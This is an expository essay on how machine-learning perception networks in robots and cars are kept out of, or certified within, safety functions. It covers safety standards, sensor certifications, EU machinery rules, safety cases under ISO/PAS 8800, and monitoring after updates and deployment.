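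ISO 13849 uses a checklist to address common-cause failures, in which one cause makes both channels fail. A design needs 65 of 100 points. Diversity, meaning channels that use different designs or technologies, earns 20, so two identical channels can pass with the other 80. This is reasonable for transistors, which seldom break in both channels at about the same time, but two copies of one neural network could pass the checklist and still miss the same people.

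### What robot standards require of sensors

ISO 10218 is the main standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot and Part 2 the finished installation. The 2025 edition added the rules for people and robots sharing a workspace, previously in a separate specification. One method in these rules is speed and separation monitoring. Automation World's *Collaborative Robot Safety* explains that this method works with standard industrial robots and limits speed and payload less than the alternatives, but allows no contact between a person and the moving robot. The sensors that measure the distance between them are then part of a safety function and need a performance level.

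The minimum distance is the sum of how far the person walks before the robot has stopped, how far the robot moves before it starts to brake, its braking distance, and a margin for reach and measurement error. The standard walking speed is 1.6 metres per second. For a robot arm that moves at 2 metres per second, with a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, a braking time of 0.3 seconds and a margin of 0.2 metres, the sum is

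1.6 × 0.4 + 2 × 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 1.34 metres

If the sensor took one second to respond, about as long as the MathWorks network takes for one frame, the distance would grow to 4.6 metres. The calculation must use the longest possible response time, so a time that 99.9% of frames meet, as in MLPerf Automotive, is not enough.

Another standard, IEC 61496, governs the design and application of protective equipment that detects people without touching them, according to Texas Instruments (2025). For driverless industrial trucks, including many warehouse robots, ISO 3691-4 requires PL d for detecting people. Its test objects are two cylinders. One is 200 mm in diameter and 600 mm long and lies across the truck's path like a fallen person. The other is 70 mm in diameter and 400 mm tall and stands upright like a leg. A sensor passes by detecting these shapes, without having to recognise anything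 as human.

### The sensor stops the robot and the network plans

Because the standard only requires detecting shapes, a simple sensor is enough. According to Machine Design's *New 3D Ultrasonic Sensor Technology Dramatically Reduces Costs and Improves Safety*, mobile robots normally carry safety-certified 2D lidars. Such a lidar sweeps a laser beam around the robot at about shin height and checks whether each measured distance falls within a protective field, an area in front of the robot that grows with the robot's speed. If anything enters the field, a safety controller stops the motors. The segmentation network runs on a separate computer that can suggest routes but can't override the stop.

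Suppose the network labels a worker in grey overalls as floor. The planner sends the robot straight at the worker, but the safety sensor's beam hits the worker's leg and the robot stops a short distance away, so the mistake only delays a delivery. In ISO 26262's terms, this is the split into ASIL D and QM, in which the network is the QM part and carries no safety level.

An independent safety channel can keep the segmentation network out of the safety function only if its sensor can detect the hazard behind every dangerous mistake the network might make. A horizontal laser beam doesn't detect the drop at the edge of a loading dock, so if the network labels the drop as floor, the robot goes over the edge, possibly onto someone below. The beam can also miss the forks of a parked forklift truck if they stick out above it. The team has to go through such hazards one at a time and find another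 protection for each, such as a downward-facing sensor or a barrier at the dock. If it can't find one for a hazard, the network has a safety function, even if the team hasn't documented it.

### Two certifications from 2026

Newer sensors are designed to cover the space that a flat beam misses. Sensory Robotics' SR-1 monitors the area around an existing industrial robot arm with 3D time-of-flight sensors, which measure how long light takes to return. Vision Systems Design's *Sensory Robotics Launches UL-Certified 3D Virtual Robot Safety System* (2026), a company announcement, describes an arm that runs at full speed while the area is clear, slows as a person approaches, and stops if anyone or anything comes too close. UL certified the system under UL 1740, a robot safety standard, and validated it to PL d, Category 3. Its PFHd is 1.73 × 10⁻⁷, or 173 FIT.

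The ADAR sensor from the Norwegian company Sonair uses ultrasound. It sends out pulses, and software works out from the echoes in which direction and how far away an object is. exida's *EC Type-Examination Certificate* (2026), dated 29 June, rates it at PL d, Category 2, and SIL 2. The certificate breaks down the failure rates:

| Kind of failure | Rate (FIT) |
|---|---|
| Safe | 394 |
| Dangerous, detected by self-tests | 2,801 |
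| Dangerous, undetected | 150 |
| Total | 3,345 |

The self-tests detect 2,801 of the 2,951 FIT of dangerous failures, a diagnostic coverage of 95%. They lower the rate of undetected dangerous failures from nearly 3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is in the band for PL c, to 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. These figures cover only the sensor. exida requires the designer to add up the failure rates of all the products in the safety function, so an installation that needs two sensors to watch two sides of a robot starts with 300 FIT. The controller and the motor cut-off must then fit within the remaining 700 FIT of the 1,000 FIT limit.

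ADAR's safety function does not appear to rely on machine learning. The certificate describes it as detecting people, body parts or hazardous objects above a certain size in a protective zone, so it does not need to tell them apart. In Machine Design's *Sonair Hits Robotics Milestone with First Certified 3D Ultrasonic Safety Sensor*, Sonair's chief executive, Knut Sandven, calls the safety channel deterministic and recommends keeping it independent of AI perception.

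Whether the SR-1 uses machine learning is less clear. Its announcement doesn't mention it. Robotics and Automation News (2026) links the prediction of human movement to another product, SR-Insight, and Intelligent Machine Guild's *SR-1 Certified Fenceless Safety*, a notice for a webinar with the company, presents AI-driven safety as something still to come. But Mark Gagas, the company's chief operating officer, says in fineeng.eu's *Competitive Advantage* that the SR-1 can ignore known vehicles while still protecting people, so it must have some way to distinguish the two.

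That doesn't require a neural network. The claims of a patent on 3D workspace monitoring, published by USPTO.report, describe a system that treats a detected item as human unless it is part of the robot or the workpiece, or an outside source has identified it. A vehicle could identify itself by reporting its position. The certified part of the SR-1 probably doesn't use learning either, but the company's descriptions don't confirm this. This matters to a buyer because if a network identifies known vehicles, a person it mistakes for one loses protection.

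### Should AI stay out of the safety function?

Michael Bearman takes the firmest position in EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* (2026). Sandven similarly argues that engineers can calculate the worst case for echo-based sensing, because sound travels at a known speed and an echo either returns within a set time or doesn't. He also says that real redundancy comes from using different kinds of sensors, not from adding more of the same sensor.

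Engineers know which properties of an object affect an ultrasonic echo, such as size, distance, angle and material, and can test the worst combinations. Nobody has a comparable list for a segmentation network. "Deterministic" is a poor name for this advantage, because a trained network with fixed weights can also give the same output for the same input. A simple sensor still has performance limits. Thick, soft clothing reflects ultrasound weakly, and the 150 FIT on ADAR's certificate doesn't cover cases where the sensor misses someone in a padded coat while all its parts work. But testers who know about this weakness can check for it by putting a padded coat in front of the sensor.

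Sandven sells the kind of sensor that his argument favours. His examples of what flat laser beams miss, such as the head and torso of a crouching worker, are also things ADAR is designed to detect. The physics behind these examples is still sound, and the advice about independence would also apply to a competitor's product. Pepperl+Fuchs, for example, sells an ultrasonic safety sensor with two independent channels at Category 3, PL d, so the claim that ADAR is the first applies only to 3D sensors.

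The strongest objection to a simple safety sensor is that it can't tell a person from a box, so it has to treat every box as a person. The robot stops for a carton at the edge of an aisle and waits until someone moves it. In the University of Cincinnati's *Fences down, human-robot collaboration up for Sensory Robotics* (2026), Gagas says a safety stop in a traditional installation can take up to 10 minutes to clear, though he has a product to sell and the university is a partner of his company. Frequent needless stops are also a safety problem because they tempt people to shrink the protective field or bypass the sensor. The designer also has to choose one distance for both people and pallets, and a distance that is comfortable for people may leave the robot unable to pass through a crowded aisle.

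A learned detector could make that distinction. Arora, Subramanian and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned an object-detection network on 3D lidar data and used its output to control a robot by speed and separation monitoring. Their data came from 17 people doing set tasks near the robot. This shows that the control loop works, but it can't establish a dangerous-miss rate in the PL d band, because showing fewer than one dangerous miss per million hours would take about 3 million hours without a dangerous miss.

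For most warehouses, designers who keep the network out of the stop function have the better case, because a needless stop wastes minutes and missing a person can kill someone. The network can still be used to add caution, as long as it never removes any. For example, the robot can keep an extra metre away from anything the network labels as a person, while the certified sensor still stops it for everything else. If the network fails, people lose the extra metre but keep the basic protection. Letting the network override the sensor when it labels an object as a box would make the network part of the safety function.

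Some methods need no training data. Intel describes an algorithm called HistoDepth, which uses statistics from 3D distance sensors to separate the moving parts of a robot's workspace from the stationary ones. A robot could then ignore a shelf that has stood there all day. It might also ignore a worker who sits still for long enough, so a designer would have to limit what the algorithm may classify as background.

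### Learned safety functions in European machinery law

European law permits machines to use safety functions based on machine learning. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027. According to IBF Solutions, a correction changed the original date of 14 January. Type-approved cars fall under separate legislation.

Annex I of the regulation lists products that an outside body must assess before sale. The list includes safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning, and machines with such systems built in. It is debatable whether this covers a network with frozen weights, which changed during training but stays the same in the machine. If it doesn't, nearly every segmentation network in use would be exempt, including one used to trigger braking for a person, and much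 of the rule's purpose would be defeated.

The EU's AI Act would have added its own requirements for high-risk AI, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed this for machinery. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). The EU cites overlaps between the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation as a reason for the change. The European Commission now has to write the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems into the Machinery Regulation, and the new rules should apply by 2 August 2028.

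Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, object on behalf of the European Trade Union Confederation. In their hypothetical example, a forklift's AI fails to recognise one of the driver's colleagues stepping out from behind boxes, the emergency brake does not engage, and the driver has to stop the truck. Afterwards, there is no record of whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault. They fear that the transfer will weaken the safeguards, and say the Machinery Regulation currently has no AI-specific obligations equivalent to the AI Act's.

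Their complaint about timing is weaker than it looks. The same amendment also postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules for AI in other regulated products to 2 August 2028, so machinery will not be later than the rest if the Commission meets its deadline. The Machinery Regulation already requires machines with self-evolving or autonomous control to record data on safety-related decisions and keep them for a year. But those records are meant to show authorities that the machine complies with the law, so the forklift driver in the example might still never see them. Ståhl and Romani are also right that the content of the new rules is unknown. Until the new rules have their own standards, manufacturers can rely on those for the AI Act, whose late arrival the European Union gives as one reason for the postponement.

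The amendment also newly defines a "safety component" as any part whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety, or whose failure endangers them. A segmentation network that only plans routes is probably not a safety component as long as a certified sensor stops the robot regardless of the network's output. If the same network is the robot's only protection against driving off a loading dock, it is a safety component because its failure endangers people.

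### When stopping is not safe

All the robot designs above depend on a safe state, a condition without unreasonable risk that the machine can enter when something goes wrong. For a warehouse robot this is usually standing still, but an engineer has to check for exceptions, such as a truck that drops its load if it brakes hard.

A car on a motorway can't use a warehouse robot's sensor rule. At 130 km/h, with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and firm braking at 8 m/s², it needs about 92 metres to stop. At the usual two-second following distance, the vehicle ahead is only 72 metres away, so a 92-metre protective field would almost always contain another vehicle and the car would brake constantly. Its safety channel therefore has to determine which objects are in its lane and how fast they are moving, and if an object is stationary, distinguish a plastic bag from a person. That takes much of the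 same perception that the channel is supposed to check, so a car can't easily leave its network at QM.

A car that stops in its lane after a failure may be hit from behind, so it has to keep driving until it reaches the hard shoulder or an exit. During that time, it needs a second channel that can find the lane and avoid obstacles. The backup computer is unlikely to develop a random hardware fault in so short a time. If it works at the start and has a dangerous failure rate of 1,000 FIT, the chance that it fails during a 36-second manoeuvre is one in 100 million. But if low sun blinded the main camera, a backup camera facing the same way will be useless from the start.

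A drone that cuts its motors at a height of 50 metres hits the ground about three seconds later at more than 110 km/h. Hovering is safer, but it requires working motors, position sensors and a charged battery, and it only postpones the landing. To land, the drone has to find ground without people on it, and on many drones the camera is the only sensor that can do this. A segmentation network used to find a landing site therefore performs a safety function after something else has already gone wrong.

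Walking robots have the same difficulty indoors. Machine Design presents ADAR as a safety backstop for humanoid robots, and the sensor could well detect a person who comes too close. But a two-legged robot needs power to balance, so if it responds by cutting power, it may fall on that person. It could crouch or step back first, but then the motors and balance software become part of the safety function and also need a performance level. ISO has started work on ISO 25785-1, a standard for robots that have to balance actively.

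## What a safety case or certificate establishes

A carmaker has to persuade other people that its car is safe enough to sell, even after it has protected the network's memory, tested the network in fog and added a second channel. It usually does this with a safety case, sometimes with a certificate from an outside body.

### The parts of a safety case

BSI's *Safety case* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary for automated vehicles, defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific application in a specific operating environment.

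A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the network misses at most one in 1,000 pedestrians in the car's lane". Evidence is a record that supports a claim, such as a report of 3,000 test encounters without a miss. The argument is the reasoning for why the evidence is enough to support the claim. An assumption is something the team relies on without supporting it, such as that the test encounters are as varied as real ones. If that assumption is wrong, for example because none of the 3,000 pedestrians wore grey on wet asphalt, the claim can be false even though the report is accurate.

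Engineers can diagram a safety case's argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) gives each kind of element its own shape and marks any claim that still lacks support with a hollow diamond. The diagram makes gaps easier to find, but SCSC, the British club for safety engineers that published the standard, warns that using the notation does not make the argument true.

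A complete safety case may also cover only a narrow set of conditions. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents a safety case for the network in SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency-braking system, with all 34 documents that the AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems) method prescribes. The case covers only simulated driving on country roads. The developers built SMIRK in a simulator and stress that nobody should ever use it in a real vehicle.

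Conformity with a standard means only that a product or process meets that standard's requirements. ISO's *Conformity assessment* describes a certificate as an independent body's written assurance of this. ISO writes standards but does not issue certificates. Gaia-X's *Attestation* quotes the ISO/IEC definition of such a statement, under which the assurance is not in itself a legal guarantee.

Certificates also differ in whether they cover a product or a process. exida's certificate for the ADAR ultrasonic sensor lists the product's failure rates. TÜV NORD's certificate for the car-parts maker HELLA covers the company's "Functional Safety Management and Development Process".

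### A stop-sign detector under ISO/PAS 8800

In January 2025, BSI published a worked example of a safety case, *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025). It applies ISO/PAS 8800 to a network that draws boxes around road signs in camera images. The example covers the network's mistakes and assumes that another part of the safety case deals with hardware faults and systematic faults in the computer.

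The team starts with the number of stop signs that the car may miss per 1,000 miles. Dividing this by the number of stop signs it expects to meet gives the acceptable chance of missing any one of them. The car sees each sign in many frames, so the team also decides how many detections the software needs before it acts, and how far away the sign may be at that point. This leads to three safety requirements:

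- SR1: the network detects stop signs on the planned path, in the right place, in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres.
- SR2: where no stop sign exists, it "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame".
- SR3: it places each stop sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

Two of these are ambiguous. Read literally, SR2 permits a false stop sign in 99 frames out of 100. Hawkins presumably means that the network must be right in more than 99% of such frames. At 30 frames per second, that still allows a false sign every 3.3 seconds on average.

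SR1 doesn't specify whether the 95% applies to each sign or to all frames together. At 50 km/h, a car covers 80 metres in about 173 frames. If the team pools the frames from 100 signs, the network can miss five of the signs in every frame and still meet the requirement.

### From three requirements to one score

Developers can't train a network directly on SR1 to SR3, so the team translates them into a machine-learning requirement. The mean average precision (mAP) for stop signs must be at least 0.90 throughout stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, light, obstruction and damage to the sign. Average precision accounts for both missed signs and false detections over all confidence thresholds. It also depends on position, because a predicted box counts as correct only if it overlaps the true box enough.

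Meeting the average precision limit does not ensure that a network meets SR1. A network that finds 90% of the signs and never raises a false alarm has an average precision of 0.90, so it passes, but it misses 10% of the signs, twice as many as SR1 allows. Raising the limit to 0.95 would not be enough either, because average precision summarises performance across all confidence thresholds and the car uses only one.

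Position has a similar problem. Suppose the software judges distance by the size of the box, and the camera has a focal length of 2,250 pixels. A sign 75 centimetres wide is then 21 pixels wide from 80 metres away. A box with half the correct area has an overlap of 0.5, a common pass mark, but its size corresponds to a sign 113 metres away. Hawkins asks the team to show that a box with too little overlap also violates the 1.2-metre limit, but the argument depends on the converse, that every box that violates the limit also fails the overlap test.

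Hawkins requires a justification that the threshold satisfies all three safety requirements, so a careful reviewer should catch both problems. Without a safety case, the team might never have written down the step where these problems occur.

### Data, measures and evidence

Each requirement for the data has a check and, in most cases, something that the check leaves open:

| Requirement | What the team in the example does | What remains open |
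|---|---|---|
| Images resemble those from the car's camera | Uses a different camera with the same resolution and comparable performance | Height and angle of the camera |
| All signs are ones found on UK roads | Removes irrelevant signs from images taken in Germany | British signs that German roads lack |
| Each box contains the whole sign, even if something hides part of it | Trains the labellers and checks a random sample | How many errors the sample may contain |
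| Equal numbers of every sign | Merges rare wildlife warnings and drops surplus speed-limit signs | Whether 43 classes cover every British sign |
| Every viable combination of conditions | Adds synthetic fog, rain and glare | How well synthetic images match real ones |

The requirement to cover every combination is very demanding. The listed conditions have 1,728 combinations, or about 74,000 if each of the 43 classes needs all of them. The dataset has about 52,000 images. Many combinations can't occur on a road, but even if only a tenth of the 74,000 could, there would be an average of about seven images for each.

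The team takes a network from an autonomous truck, retrains it to produce many versions, and keeps those that meet both machine-learning requirements on internal test images. It then picks the version with the best trade-off between missed signs and false detections, and records why. A separate program rejects images that are too dark or noisy, and a rejection can put the vehicle into a safe state.

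For the final check, people who did not develop the network assemble new images, including combinations that are hard for human drivers, such as a half-hidden sign in fog and low light. The chosen network keeps an mAP of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5.

That result does not yet support the claim. The requirement lists fog as none, low, medium or high, so the team has to show which of these a haze level of 0.5 represents. Hawkins also wants the network to spot stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent driver, and an mAP score does not compare the network with drivers. If 0.5 is only medium fog, the team can improve the data or the design, or agree with the vehicle's developers that the system will not operate in anything thicker.

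Hawkins builds the argument in five fragments as the work proceeds. The argument is roughly that the network is safe enough if it meets SR1 to SR3, that it meets them if its mAP is at least 0.90 in all the stated conditions, and that the data, the development log and the final test show that it reaches this mAP. The weakest step is the claim that an mAP of 0.90 satisfies the safety requirements, and more testing cannot fix it.

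### What segmentation changes

A segmentation network labels pixels instead of drawing boxes, so most of these requirements need rewriting. A box can enclose a whole sign that is partly behind a branch, but each pixel has only one label, so if a parked car hides half of a pedestrian, the pixels there are labeled as car. To count how many people the network finds, the team needs a separate list of the people in each image. It can't balance the classes by pixels, because road covers far more of the image than people do. It could instead set a minimum number of different people, coats and encounters.

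The labels are less certain at borders. *A Multi-Annotator Study of Segmentation Noise and Uncertainty in Turbid Underwater Images* (2026) cites medical research in which labellers agreed that an object was present but drew its outline quite differently. In *Federated Medical Image Segmentation under Real-World Label Noise* (2026), labellers disagreed mainly about outlines in four of the datasets, and in three of those they also missed or added whole structures. Street scenes are easier to interpret than medical scans, though probably not in fog.

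Suppose one labeller traces a pedestrian 40 pixels wide and 100 tall a pixel inside the true outline, and another traces it a pixel outside. If the pedestrian were a rectangle, the overlap between their labels would be

(38 × 98) / (42 × 102) = 0.87

A requirement that the network reach an IoU of 0.90 for such pedestrians would be too strict to verify with these labels. The team could leave a strip along each border out of the score, but if the strip covered four pixels on either side of the border, a leg eight pixels wide would not be scored at all.

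A pedestrian's feet need the most accurate labels, because the software uses an obstacle's lower edge to calculate its distance. With a camera 1.5 metres above a flat road and the same focal length, a one-pixel error changes the calculated distance by about half a metre for a pedestrian at 40 metres and by almost 2 metres for one at 80 metres. Labels accurate only to a pixel therefore could not be used to check the 1.2-metre limit for stop signs at 80 metres.

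*A Novel Method to Evaluate Models on Unreliable, Noisy and Inconsistent Labels* (2026) addresses how to score models when the labels are unreliable, using data that includes Cityscapes. But better scoring can't recover a pedestrian whom every labeller missed, so the data requirements should set separate limits for imprecise outlines and missing people.

Replacing mAP with mIoU would repeat the mistake in the stop-sign example, because good results can offset dangerous ones in both metrics. A safety case for segmentation needs separate limits for missed pedestrians and false obstacles. mIoU is still useful for comparing versions of the network.

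### From a conforming process to a safe network

A process's conformance to the standard implies that the network it produces is safe only if several further premises are true, and each of them can be false.

A team can follow every step of a safety standard correctly and still produce a dangerous network if the targets it started from were wrong. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) points out that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes someone has already turned the acceptable risk of the whole vehicle into targets for the AI component. The paper argues that nobody has done so for Level 3 systems, in which the car drives itself but a person must take over on request.

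The team must also have done what the standard asks, and the assessor must have judged this correctly. Standards leave room for interpretation. *On the efficacy of safety-related software standards* (2014) describes cases from assessors' own work. In one, a product declared to conform was unfit for safe use, and the others suggested a risk of the same outcome. That one case shows that conformity does not guarantee safety, but a few anecdotes can't show how common the problem is, and confidentiality agreements keep the details out of the paper.

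Good development work must also produce a good network. *Nothing is Certain but Doubt and Tests* (2014) argues that establishing a direct link between standards and safety is infeasible, because the result also depends on the engineers, their managers and their tools. For a segmentation network, the result depends on the images too. Two teams could follow the same data process in different cities, and only one might collect enough images of grey coats.

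Finally, the car must operate in the conditions that the team assumed, with the network that the team tested.

Defenders of the standards can reasonably reply that nobody can demonstrate extremely low failure rates by testing alone, so some reliance on sound methods is unavoidable. *Nothing is Certain but Doubt and Tests* also holds that better standards reduce uncertainty. The general product-safety rules then in force, described in *A Review of Product Safety Regulations in the European Union* (2021), similarly presumed a product safe if it met the relevant harmonised standards. More importantly, ISO/PAS 8800 requires the team to test the network against its safety requirements, with pass-fail criteria, and then confirm that the requirements hold in the vehicle, so good paperwork alone can't make up for a network that fails.

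This reply justifies the narrower conclusion that the network met its stated requirements in the stated tests. In the stop-sign example, that network could still miss one sign in ten. Buyers have a strong reason for doubt if a team can't show conformity, but they need to see the team's requirements and results even if it can.

### Mobileye's emergency-braking certificate

On 22 October 2026, the German testing and certification company TÜV SÜD gave the driver-assistance company Mobileye an inspection certificate for automatic emergency braking. According to Gasgoo's *Mobileye Receives TÜV SÜD's First AEB Development and Testing Certificate* (2026), an independent audit confirmed that Mobileye's development process for this function complies with ISO 21448. The audit covered the process and controls for identifying, assessing and reducing risks, including those from the limits of sensors and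 perception.

| Question from a carmaker | Does the certificate answer it? |
|---|---|
| Does Mobileye look systematically for conditions that could make the braking fail? | Yes |
| Has it defined who is responsible for safety work? | Yes, according to its chief safety officer, Almog Shany |
| How often does the system miss a pedestrian or brake for nothing? | No |
| Does the computer meet the limits for random hardware faults? | No, that belongs to ISO 26262 |
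| Will the next version of the network be as good? | No, though the same process should apply to it |

The certificate is still worth having, because a supplier that doesn't search systematically for triggering conditions would probably discover a problem such as low sun on wet asphalt only after a crash. But a carmaker should also ask Mobileye for the test results, because two suppliers with the same certificate could have very different miss rates.

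Headlines can blur the difference between approving a company's safety processes and showing that its cars drive safely. Mobileye (2026) titled a May blog post "TÜV SÜD Certifies Mobileye's AV Safety Approach for SAE Level 4". The post describes a formal recommendation of the company's safety management system under an EU regulation, after a year-long review. That system consists of policies, processes and responsibilities, so the recommendation doesn't establish how well any car drives.

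### Which evidence survives an update

Carmakers can change a segmentation network after they have sold the car. Liotou, Tzelalidou and Christodoulou (2026), in *The Rise of the Software-Defined Vehicle*, describe remote updates as a core part of new vehicle designs. A single update can make evidence about a particular network outdated, but a process certificate may remain valid through many updates. TÜV NORD's, for example, lasts as long as the technical rules behind the assessment do, unless it expires or TÜV NORD revokes it.

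An update can change how the network responds to faults even if it doesn't change the weights' values. At a quantization scale of 0.01, the computer stores a weight of 0.54 as 54, or 00110110 in binary. At a scale of 0.012, it stores the same weight as 45, or 00101101, which differs in four of the eight bits. Flipping the highest bit turns the weight into −0.74 at the old scale and about −1.00 at the new one. In a 32-bit floating-point network, if retraining moved a weight from 0.999 to 1.001, flipping bit 30 would produce NaN instead of a huge number.

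| Change | Evidence to redo | Evidence that can usually stand |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Accuracy in all conditions, fault injection, activation limits, stored checksums, confidence thresholds, review of any new images | Hazard analysis, the chip's raw fault rates, response time if the design is the same |
| New number format or scale | Accuracy in fog, at night and on unknown objects, fault injection, limits and checksums, response time | Hazard analysis, review of the training images |
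| New chip | Hardware failure rates, diagnostic coverage, faults in the arithmetic, response time, comparison of outputs | Hazard analysis, review of the training images, accuracy tests if the outputs are identical |

The last condition matters because the same network can give different results on another chip, as the 16-bit version of PixOOD did on a Jetson. ISO/PAS 8800 requires the team to identify differences between the development computer and the one in the car, and to assess how they affect safety.

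A retrained network can miss fewer pedestrians overall and still miss some that the old network found. Suppose the old network misses 10 of 10,000 test pedestrians and the new one misses 8, only one of whom the old network also missed. The team should look at the other seven before release, because they may share a feature, such as a pushchair, that is more common on the road than in the test.

A team can use GSN to find out what an update affects. They can attach the network's version, number format and chip to a claim as context, which applies to the whole argument below that claim. When one of them changes, the team reviews that part of the diagram. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* recommends documenting how separate systems interact, for example with an assumption about one system in the argument for another. If the camera's safety case relies on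 the lidar to detect people in dark clothing, the team must also review that case when the lidar's software is updated.

### Monitoring cars in service

Some assumptions can be tested only after the cars are on the road. A clause in ISO 21448 covers what to observe in this phase and how to evaluate and resolve problems. ISO/PAS 8800 requires the dataset process to take account of insufficiencies that appear after deployment. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) notes that such findings also feed into the AI safety requirements. Methods for writing safety cases have been slower to cover this phase, and *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) criticises one of them, AMLAS, for concentrating on development.

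Simply counting how often the cars meet pedestrians can help check a safety case. If the case assumes one pedestrian in the lane every 10 hours but the cars meet one every 4 hours, there will be two and a half times as many misses as predicted, even though the network is no more likely to miss each one than assumed.

Logs from error-correcting memory can be used to test the hardware assumptions in the same way. The fleet of a million cars in the failure-rate budget would log about 1,200 upsets a day in the original network's 8-bit weights at the higher of the two upset rates that Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues quote, and about 5 a day at the lower. One day of logs would show which rate is closer to the real one.

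Detecting a mistake by the network requires a second source of information. Suppose the lidar detects a person where the segmentation map shows only road. The car brakes and saves the recording. An engineer replays it on a computer known to work correctly, gets the same map and sees in the recording a grey coat against wet asphalt. The team adds this to its list of known insufficiencies, searches other recordings for similar scenes and estimates how often they occur. It may have to make the cars slow down on wet roads until a fix is ready. For a lasting fix, the team adds a data requirement for grey coats, collects new images, retrains the network and runs the tests in the table above. It then updates the claims that relied on the old results.

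Two proposals would connect such findings to the safety case more directly. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) describes a monitor that links each safety goal to a formal rule, the monitor's results while the system runs, and a log. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) calculates confidence in the safety case for a parking system's object detector and links that confidence to evidence from operation. An assessor could then see which claim had been weakened by errors in operation, provided the monitor detected them.

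If the camera and the lidar both miss a person, the log contains no disagreement between them. The team can look for such cases in collision reports and drivers' complaints, and can have people watch a random sample of complete recordings. This is slow because joint misses should be rare.
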